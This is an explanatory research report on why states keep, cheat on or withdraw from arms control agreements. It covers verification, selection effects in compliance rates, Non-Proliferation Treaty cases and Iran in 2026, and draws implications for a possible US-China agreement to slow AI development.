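# What predicts whether states keep, cheat on or leave arms control agreements, and what this implies for an AI slowdown

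## What counts as keeping, breaking or leaving an arms control agreement?

An arms control agreement is a written commitment between states to limit their weapons, their armed forces or how they use them. Some of these agreements have held for generations, while others failed because a party cheated in secret, broke the terms openly, or gave notice and left. Political scientists and historians have compared the cases to learn why some agreements last and others fail. Their work has recently become relevant to AI, because the United States and China might agree to slow the development of the most capable systems, and the history of arms control shows how such agreements between rivals usually turn out.

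The usual definition of arms control comes from the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. In 1961 they defined it as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, builds on this definition, which covers much more than Cold War missile treaties. It includes demilitarised strips along borders and the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany. This breadth matters because a pattern that holds for terms dictated to a defeated country may not hold for a bargain between equals, which an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would be.

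### Keeping, cheating and leaving

Compliance is conduct that stays within an agreement's limits, whether or not the agreement is the reason for it. A country that never wanted landmines complies with a landmine ban without effort. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) distinguishes primary duties, such as never using chemical weapons, from secondary ones, such as sending specified information to the treaty's secretariat on time. Strictly speaking, sending that information late is therefore also non-compliance. The law of treaties uses a separate term, "material breach", for violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, and a material breach entitles the other parties to suspend or end the treaty. Many lesser breaches have mundane causes. A working paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, mentions commanders in the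 field who do not know an agreement's details.

Defection means any abandonment of the agreed restraint, by covert violation, open breach or withdrawal. Several other kinds of conduct look like defection, or lead to it, and the historical record often runs them together:

- Covert violation, or cheating: a state secretly does what the agreement forbids while remaining a party. The Soviet Union kept up a biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 ban.
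- Open breach: a state exceeds the limits and makes no secret of it. Germany announced in March 1935 that it was bringing back conscription, which Versailles prohibited.
- Withdrawal: a state leaves openly, usually under a clause that requires notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002.
- Suspension: a state stops carrying out its duties but does not leave. Russia did this in 2023 with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, while promising to stay under its numerical ceilings.
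- Obstruction of inspectors: a state bars inspectors from places that they ask to see under the agreement. North Korea did so at its Yongbyon nuclear complex in the early 1990s.
- Honest dispute: the parties read a vague term differently. The 1963 test ban used "debris" in its English text and "osadki" in its Russian one, words with slightly different meanings, and the two sides argued over whether Soviet underground tests that leaked only radioactive gas across the border broke it.

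Most of these examples come from the International Group on Global Security's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a study by eight specialists. It concludes that flagrant cheating is the exception and that most compliance disputes concern ambiguous activities. It also cautions against overlooking small matters, because a series of minor refusals, such as turning away an inspector, can amount to a material breach.

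Some cases fit more than one category. Withdrawal is lawful, and Dunworth points out that international law accepts it as a response to another party's wrongdoing. The United States withdrew in 2019 from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, because it had concluded that Russia was developing a forbidden one. This case is both an American withdrawal and a Russian violation, so a researcher who must record a single cause for the treaty's end has to choose between them. A lawful exit may harm a rival that fears falling behind as much as cheating would, though it at least comes with a warning.

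Agreements can also end without any state defecting. New START expired in February 2026. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, has a separate category for agreements overtaken by events, such as the limits the Allies placed on Italy after the Second World War. A state can also leave an agreement before ratifying it. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it was withdrawing its signature. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found no statistically significant relationship between signatories' failure to ratify and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. They suspect that domestic politics explains the failures, but their data do not measure it.

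### Verification, and how much is enough

Verification means collecting evidence on whether a party complies and judging that evidence. Specialists sometimes use the word only for the judging. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*, for example, calls the data gathering "monitoring" and reserves "verification" for the judgement, which politicians make.

The least intrusive way to monitor compliance is through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. They need no help from the country being observed. The American-Soviet treaties of the 1970s relied on them, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a joint commission handled questions that satellites couldn't settle. Those treaties also forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. But both sides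 could still block spying on matters outside the treaty, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls the line between what the treaties forbade and what they allowed very sensitive.

In on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit facilities on a party's territory. Some visits are routine, while others, called challenge inspections, follow an accusation by another party. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a separate system for civilian nuclear material, called safeguards, which combines bookkeeping with inspection. Who inspects depends heavily on the number of parties. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Who Watches?* used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. The parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95 percent) in bilateral agreements, but under 53 percent of those in multilateral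 agreements, where treaty bodies and other institutions did much of the rest.

No inspection system catches every violation, so governments need a rule for how much verification is enough. The best-known American rule comes from Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator who defended the INF Treaty before the Senate. Under this rule, which Hafemeister (2005) reproduces in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, verification is effective if the United States would detect the other side exceeding the limits "in any militarily significant way" early enough to respond and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

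A violation is militarily significant if it is large enough to change the balance of power before the other side can respond. The same hidden stockpile may therefore be tolerable to a state that can rearm within months but not to one that would need five years. This standard also means that "effective" verification never had to be complete. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of the hearings, Nitze conceded that no regime could rule out a few missiles hidden somewhere in the Soviet Union. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director said he could accept that because the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train crews on them or maintain bases for them without detection, and without all this the missiles would not be a usable force. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal,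 would offer hope of a guarantee, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on American soil.

In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker tightened the standard, telling the Senate that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. The reasoning behind the standard suits missiles better than some other weapons, because a missile force needs visible support and decays without it. Biological weapons need very little such support, and the International Group on Global Security says a state could do the forbidden work more or less in a closet.

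### Which agreements researchers count

Vaynman finds about 225 bilateral and multilateral agreements since 1713, which makes arms control only somewhat more common than war between states. Her Adversarial Agreements Dataset covers conventional arms limits, bans on chemical and biological weapons, treaties that end wars, demilitarised zones and measures such as advance notice of military exercises. An agreement has to be in writing, but it need not be a treaty. The dataset is organised by pairs of states and includes pairs that reached no agreement, for comparison. It also grades how much information each agreement requires the parties to give, from self-reporting up to inspection. Vaynman uses it mainly to explain whether rivals sign and how much monitoring they accept, which she links to domestic political upheaval. Although it is the largest collection of cases, it was not built to explain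 whether states keep the agreements they sign.

Other collections use different criteria. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* lists every agreement that states have proposed since 1945, with any dates of signature and entry into force. It therefore includes failed proposals but omits the interwar years, when several of the best-documented collapses took place. Lippert's *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (2024) studies 22 European cases since the First World War. It counts only legally binding limits on military capabilities between rivals and excludes export controls, the non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and universal humanitarian bans, so it leaves out the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the landmine ban. His 2025 thesis lists 37 European agreements and gives his own judgement of whether each succeeded or failed.

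Uppsala's database, AMC Data, covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how much oversight they provide. At the highest level, an independent body checks what states report. At the next, states report but nobody checks, and below that they only consult one another. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures and those on ratification and inspectors come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, so they are preliminary.

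A percentage from one of these collections doesn't apply to the others. A 50% success rate among the agreements between European rivals that Lippert studied would not mean the same thing as a 50% success rate in a collection that includes border hotlines.

### Why the record of violations is incomplete

Secret cheating becomes known only when someone discovers it or the cheater confesses, so the number of undetected cases is unknown. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was largely unknown before the 1991 Gulf War, although the IAEA was applying full safeguards there. Moscow admitted to its biological weapons programme in 1992, twenty years after signing the treaty banning such weapons. The United States learned of 72 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe that had not been declared under the INF Treaty only when East Germany announced in 1990 that it was getting rid of its own.

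The gaps in the record also depend on how closely an agreement is monitored. Inspectors record even minor breaches, so an agreement with inspectors accumulates a long list of them. The American list for the INF Treaty includes missiles parked briefly outside the boundary of a site where the Soviets were about to destroy them. An agreement without inspectors can go decades with no recorded breaches. Simple counts of violations may therefore make the best-monitored treaties appear to have the worst compliance.

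False alarms have the opposite effect, making states look less compliant than they are. Before the 2003 war, American officials and their allies cited satellite and human intelligence of Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist. Some accusations remain unresolved. For example, scientists still disagree about whether a flash over the southern ocean in September 1979 was a nuclear test.

There is also no neutral judge to settle such cases. As of 2007, the International Group on Global Security had found no arms control treaty that required an accused state to answer before an independent court and accept its ruling. The parties decide in councils where friendships and vetoes affect the outcome. By then, the IAEA had found several states in breach of their safeguards agreements, but no body had formally found any of them in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself, which does not contain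 the word "compliance".

Much of what researchers code as a violation thus begins as one government's accusation, and official compliance reports are partly political documents. In 1987 President Reagan charged the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation of the treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. According to Hafemeister, who was then the State Department's technical lead on testing, the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA saw no probable violation, while the arms control agency and the two defence bodies did. The dispute was about geology. Rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of a blast's seismic energy than rock under the Soviet site, so analysts who used Nevada as their reference overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. On-site measurements followed in 1988, and the first President Bush dropped the charge in 1990. Hafemeister believes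 the original finding served to relieve pressure for a complete test ban. He had taken a side in the dispute, so his account of the motive deserves some caution, but the reversal is documented.

He makes a similar complaint about the compliance report that the executive branch sent to Congress in 1993. The report gave four pages to violations of the INF Treaty and a fifth of a page to compliance with it, although the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty.

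### The main agreements

Most of the evidence on whether states keep or break arms control agreements comes from a handful of them. Dunworth gives the dates of the four global treaties in this group, and Lippert records which of the European agreements have lapsed.

| Agreement | Signed (in force) | What it limited | Monitoring | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Versailles | 1919 (1920) | German army of 100,000 men; no tanks, submarines or air force | Allied control commissions inside Germany | Ended; Germany openly repudiated the limits in 1935 |
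| Washington and London naval treaties | 1922, 1930, 1936 | Size and number of warships | Left to each state | Ended; Japan gave notice in 1934 and war finished the rest |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 (1970) | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | IAEA safeguards | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1972 (1975) | All biological and toxin weapons | No inspectors; information exchanges and a right to complain to the UN Security Council | In force |
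| ABM Treaty | 1972 (1972) | American and Soviet missile defences | National technical means; a joint commission | Ended; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 (1988) | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection, including a permanent post at a missile factory; national technical means | Ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew |
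| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | 1990 (1992) | Tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters | Data exchanges and on-site inspection | No longer in effect; Russia withdrew in 2023 and NATO members suspended it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | 1993 (1997) | All chemical weapons | Declarations and international inspection, with challenge inspections available | In force |
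| Landmine ban (Ottawa Convention) | 1997 (1999) | All anti-personnel mines | Published national reports; no standing inspectorate | In force; Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal in 2025 |
| New START | 2010 (2011) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on each side, by treaty counting rules | On-site inspection, data exchanges and national technical means | Expired in February 2026 with no successor |

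## Do high compliance rates show that agreements restrain states?

Flagrant cheating on arms control agreements seems to be the exception. This could be because the agreements restrain the states that sign them, or because those states never wanted what the agreements forbid. Lawyers and political scientists have argued over these two explanations since the early 1990s. If the second is right, a state's good record is little evidence of how it would behave under an agreement that required it to give up something it wanted.

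### The managerial view

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), the best-known statement of the optimistic view, argues that governments tend to keep their treaties and seldom break them on purpose. It gives three reasons. Following an existing rule saves officials from weighing costs and benefits again. States choose which treaties to join, usually after long bargaining at home and abroad, so the terms tend to suit them. Officials also generally feel bound by law.

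They offer no compliance rate and doubt that anyone could calculate one, because a researcher would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt a general tendency to comply as a working assumption, since they think neither it nor the opposite claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, can be tested.

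When a state departs from a treaty's terms, Chayes and Chayes usually blame ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic changes take. When the Soviet Union broke up, there were worries that some of its successors lacked the skills or money to destroy weapons as the START treaty on long-range nuclear forces required. Ambiguity caused more trouble. The ABM Treaty required certain radars to stand "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. It then built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Of the many violations that the United States alleged, this is the only one that Chayes and Chayes treat as beyond dispute. Some observers thought that American silence over the earlier radars had encouraged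 it. If so, the case also supports critics of their view, because both the vague rule and the failure to object contributed to a clear breach.

These critics call it the "managerial" school because its members see a breach as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. The school recommends better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency, and expects little from sanctions.

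### Shallow agreements are easy to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but argue that this may be because states choose treaties that are easy to keep. They imagine a school board member comparing orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes in concert, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without checking whether the one that rehearses less now plays easier music. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to break.

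Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating while the other cooperates, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In their example, two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement agree on equal cuts. If one cheats, the other suspends the deal for a set number of periods. A deeper cut brings larger benefits, but the gain from cheating grows faster. A cut of 5 percent holds if each side can threaten two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the payoffs and interest rate that the model assumes, so only the general result carries over to other fields, which is that deeper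 restraint requires a threat of heavier punishment. If governments cannot or will not make such threats, they'll sign shallow treaties and keep them, and an observer will see high compliance with hardly any enforcement.

The early American-Soviet nuclear agreements fit this pattern. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers. The United States had none under construction, and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

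Later treaties went deeper. START cut the nuclear delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, and neither it nor the INF and CFE treaties had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues admit that these look like counterexamples, but reply that the Soviet system was changing so much that its earlier rate of arming is no guide to what it would have done without the treaties. Their doubt is reasonable, although the INF Treaty dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The reply also makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute the success of any deep agreement to a change in what the parties wanted.

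Their main example of a deep agreement that states violated is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Neither vague wording nor a lack of capacity explains a false tonnage. They also cite the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than announced, but this is a weaker example because Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

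Downs and colleagues show that a high compliance rate is consistent with very little restraint, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that agreements restrain states. Their evidence that enforcement sustains deep arms control agreements is much weaker, because strongly enforced agreements are too rare to test whether enforcement and depth go together.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 states are invited to join a ban on some weapon. Ninety do not want the weapon, and all ninety join. The other ten want it, but five of them join anyway, and one of those five later arms in secret.

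| Group | Members of the ban | Members that arm | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that do not want the weapon | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| States that want the weapon | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| All members | 95 | 1 | 98.9% |

The ban can have held back at most four states, even though the compliance rate is 98.9 percent. It may have held back none, because those four could have stayed unarmed for lack of money or skill, or because an ally protected them. The overall rate would also hardly change if the ban worked much worse. If three of the five states that wanted the weapon had armed instead of one, compliance among those five would have fallen from 80 to 40 percent, but the overall rate would have fallen only from 98.9 to 96.8 percent.

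Comparing members with non-members makes the error worse. If all five states outside the ban arm, then 100 percent of non-members have the weapon and about 1 percent of members do. It would be wrong to credit the ban with the whole gap of about 99 percentage points, because states choose which agreements to join, so members differ from non-members beforehand. This distortion is called a selection effect.

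The example treats each state's wishes as fixed. Some of the ninety may be content without the weapon because the ban reassures them that their neighbours will not get it, and then the ban achieves more than the arithmetic suggests. Four fewer armed states could also matter a great deal. But the 80 percent figure, which rests on only five cases, is the useful one for predicting how a state will behave when it wants what an agreement forbids. The United States and China both want advanced AI, so both would be in that position under an agreement between them to slow it.

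### Do treaties constrain or screen?

The clearest statistical study of this problem is about international payments, where there are many cases and governments act openly. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that members that had made this promise were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable members that had not.

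Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of their yearly records and non-signatories in 76 percent. But much of the improvement came before countries signed. Among eventual signatories, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. This is partly because the IMF generally urged countries to sign once they had reduced or lifted their restrictions. The promise may therefore have mainly screened for countries already inclined to comply.

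Statistical controls handle this only if the researcher can measure whatever makes a country both sign and behave well, and nobody can directly measure a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein used a model that estimates which countries sign, which signatories impose restrictions and which non-signatories do. It allows unmeasured influences on signing to correlate with those on restrictions. Among signatories the correlation was strong, and the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and by almost nothing afterwards. She calculated that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the treaty effect estimated by the standard method.

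Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that plans to comply may later be tempted to break the treaty, and its promise gives it a reputation to lose. Some of the good behaviour before signature may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments were preparing to join. Simmons and Hopkins also found technical faults in the model. When they removed only its correction for selection, the estimated effect for countries one year past their last restriction rose from 13 to just 16 points. Most of the drop from 27 to 13 must therefore have come from other choices, such as how the model handled time.

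Their own method was matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looked the same beforehand. They matched countries on past restrictions and many other characteristics, including signs of a commitment to open markets such as free movement of capital. In the year after signature, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 43 points. Matching assumes that no unmeasured differences remain between the paired countries, an assumption von Stein had set out to avoid.

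The two sides' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. They measure slightly different things, but the 13-point estimate lies well within the interval around the 24-point one. Even the smaller effect is substantial. As Simmons and Hopkins point out, a country one year past its last restriction had a 24 percent chance of reimposing restrictions if it had not signed and an 11 percent chance if it had. The two sides disagree mainly about how long the effect lasts and how much of it is due to unmeasured motives, and the data do not settle either question. Arms control is even harder to study, because there are far fewer cases and the worst violations are secret. Screening may be weaker there, though, because a weapons ban open to every state has no body like the IMF to advise states against joining too early.

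### The agreements that states never sign

States also choose which agreements to make. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977) observed that governments do without verification when they trust one another or when violations would be obvious or unimportant. When cheating would be useful and easy to hide, they need monitoring, but they may be unable to agree on it, a problem that Coe and Vaynman have modelled formally. Chayes and Chayes likewise expect states that doubt one another's compliance to settle for looser terms. States should therefore mostly sign agreements where cheating is easy to see or of little use. Exceptions include the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors even though the forbidden work is easy to hide.

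The mix of agreements that states sign can greatly affect the overall compliance rate. Suppose states would keep 95 percent of agreements where cheating is easy to see, but only 60 percent of those where cheating is useful and easy to hide. If they sign nine of the first kind for every one of the second, the overall compliance rate will be 91.5 percent. Anyone who used that figure to predict whether states would keep the next agreement of the second kind would overestimate the chance by 31.5 percentage points.

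Selection also complicates comparisons between strong and weak agreements. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, discusses Virginia Page Fortna's finding that peace lasts longer when the agreement includes demilitarised zones, joint monitoring and outside guarantees. Simmons points out that governments probably accept such terms when they are especially keen to settle, and that keenness may explain the longer peace. In arms control the bias could also run the other way. Rivals who distrust each other insist on inspections, so inspected treaties may include more of the hard cases, and a simple comparison would make inspections look less useful than they are.

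### What better research designs can do

Matching avoids the crudest error, comparing states that wanted a weapon with states that never did. Fuhrmann and Lupu have applied it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But matching needs comparable states inside and outside a treaty, and these can be scarce. Simmons and Hopkins had 1,634 candidate comparisons for 66 signatories and still found acceptable matches for no more than 47 of them. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few outsiders are left to compare.

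Another approach is to compare similar cases, ideally the same actors under different rules. International limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success between 1954 and 1978. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which kept oil out of the water they discharged, and compliance became almost perfect even though the equipment was expensive. The managerial school credits transparency. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, because ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Because violations became easier to see and more expensive at the same time, the comparison shows that the design of a rule matters but not which change raised compliance.

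Researchers can also look for cases where a state unexpectedly gains a reason to break a promise. Between 2002 and 2006 the United States pressed other countries to agree never to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, in some cases by threatening to withdraw military aid. Simmons describes a study by Judith Kelley, who found that the court's member states tended to refuse if they had a strong commitment to the rule of law. The pressure came after many of them had joined, so a lack of temptation cannot explain their conduct. They may still have been unusually law-abiding from the start, and the result is little guide to how other states behave.

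Process tracing follows a decision through records and interviews to see whether the agreement affected it. The Reagan administration wanted a space-based missile defence, which the ABM Treaty restricted, and Congress insisted that tests respect the treaty's traditional meaning. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Pentagon set up a legal unit to check each proposed test against detailed internal rules. The unit usually approved devices because their power or some other design feature kept them below the treaty's threshold. The treaty therefore led a government to limit tests of a system it wanted. A compliance rate could not have shown this. The restraint depended heavily on Congress, and Moscow never saw the rules, which were classified. Process tracing needs open archives or willing witnesses, and it cannot establish how common such restraint is.

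None of these methods can show how states would have behaved under agreements they refused to sign. If cheating on an AI slowdown agreement were both valuable and easy to hide, the historical record would contain few comparable agreements.

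## Why have some members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sought nuclear weapons?

Researchers have probably done more statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) than of any other arms control agreement. The treaty allows five members, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, to keep nuclear weapons. The other 186 have renounced them and accept IAEA safeguards. Several members still wanted the weapons after renouncing them. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, counts more than 20 states that have considered acquiring nuclear weapons since the treaty took effect in 1970. Only three of those states have them today: India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which joined and later left.

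Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first three have nuclear weapons, and they stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of building them. Comparing them with members would therefore give a misleading picture of the treaty's effect. Members that wanted nuclear weapons provide better evidence.

### The members that sought weapons

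*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), names Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria as members that covertly worked towards a bomb. Taiwan, South Korea and Romania are harder to classify. The dates of pursuit below are approximate, and researchers often differ over them by several years.

| Member | Joined | Sought weapons | How it ended |
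|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | Early 1980s to 1991; some say from the 1970s | Gulf War and the inspections that followed |
| Libya | 1975 | About 1970 to 2003 | Libya admitted the programme and gave it up |
| North Korea | 1985 | From about 1980 | Announced withdrawal in 2003; first test in 2006 |
| Iran | 1970 | Late 1980s to 2003 | Organised weapons work stopped, according to American intelligence and the IAEA; Iran denies that it ever sought a bomb |
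| Syria | 1969 | About 2000 to 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had not declared |
| Taiwan (disputed) | 1970 | On and off, late 1960s to 1988 | American pressure |
| South Korea (disputed) | 1975 | Early to mid-1970s | American pressure |
| Romania (disputed) | 1970 | 1980s | Fall of the Ceaușescu government in 1989 |

South Korea's case is disputed because it ratified the treaty in April 1975, partway through its weapons programme. Archival collections listed as sources in *Signing Away the Bomb* (Kaplow 2022) date the programme to 1974–1976, so whether South Korea broke its promise depends on what it did in the programme's last year or so. The same collections date Taiwan's weapons research to 1966–1988, but Taiwan seems to have wanted the ability to build a bomb quickly, and there is no firm evidence that its leaders ever decided to build one. Romanian scientists secretly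 separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1985, which broke the country's safeguards agreement but was far too little for a weapon. Some lists of members that sought weapons also include Yugoslavia.

Libya, North Korea, Taiwan and South Korea had probably all begun seeking nuclear weapons before they joined the treaty. Some joined under pressure from a stronger state. In other cases, a different government had joined the treaty from the one that later sought weapons. Iran's monarchy ratified the treaty in 1970 and was overthrown in 1979. The Islamic Republic that replaced it seems to have become interested in nuclear weapons during its war with Iraq in the 1980s.

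Most of these states had an obvious military reason. Taiwan faced China, which first tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. South Korea faced North Korea and began its programme after the United States withdrew some 20,000 troops. Iraq faced both Iran and Israel. Libya is harder to explain this way, since no neighbour threatened its survival.

Iraq made a lot of progress towards a nuclear weapon while under inspection because, before 1991, inspectors checked that its declared nuclear material was where Iraq said it was but did not routinely look for undeclared material. Some of the secret work went on next to buildings they visited. Iraq pursued several ways of enriching uranium, including electromagnetic separators like those the United States had built in the Second World War. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from research reactor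 fuel that was under safeguards. Arms control experts cited by CSIS judged that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. Such estimates assume that the crash effort would have worked, and even then the fuel would have yielded very few bombs.

The IAEA then changed the aim of its inspections. Between 1991 and 1993, its board affirmed that inspectors should check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, which meant looking for hidden plants and material. An optional agreement from 1997, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access. More than 130 countries have accepted it, but the agency still largely missed Syria's reactor.

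International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors found evidence that North Korea had cheated. The country joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' warning. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production, but the deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty and argued that it owed only the one remaining day of notice.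 It tested a bomb in October 2006.

CSIS says no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, which is true if producing a weapon means testing one. But American intelligence agencies judged in the 1990s that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and it would have produced that plutonium while it was a member. It is safer to conclude that North Korea found it easier to finish developing nuclear weapons outside the treaty than inside it.

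### Iran in late 2026

Iran was still a party to the treaty in late November 2026, but inspectors had not seen its most important nuclear sites for almost a year and a half. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were attacked in that war too.

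Iran has kept the IAEA out of the bombed sites since the first attack. In the quarter before the agency's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. The agency has also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

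The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2026. It had made the same finding a year earlier, on the day before the bombing. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted against the resolution and both have a veto.

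Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the board that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that he has also argued that holding Iran responsible means blaming the victim. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that the agency's head sees no technical obstacle to a visit. In September Iran's president offered to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Tehran is withholding access at least partly to gain leverage in negotiations. According to SWP, Iran and many other governments also object that the attacks hit declared facilities under safeguards, where the agency had found no sign that Iran was diverting material.

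Iranian politicians are openly discussing withdrawal from the treaty. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's top security council, suggested that the country could leave if the fighting resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). By 23 November members of parliament had registered withdrawal bills but had not passed them, Tserkovny (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *Profil*. A member of the parliament's national security committee said that senior officials had ruled out leaving, according to the Egyptian newspaper *Veto* (2026). His own view was that Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing an exit earlier would bring extra harm. Under any agreement that requires notice of withdrawal, a state that expects punishment for leaving has a similar motive to stay in until it no longer fears the punishment.

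### What the statistical studies measure

Case histories of states that sought the bomb cannot show whether their circumstances were unusual, since many states with dangerous neighbours never tried. Statistical studies address this by also including states that did not seek it. They usually count each country-year as one observation, so Sweden in 1975 and Sweden in 1976 are separate observations. For each one, the researcher records whether the state was seeking weapons, along with factors such as its rivals, allies and industry.

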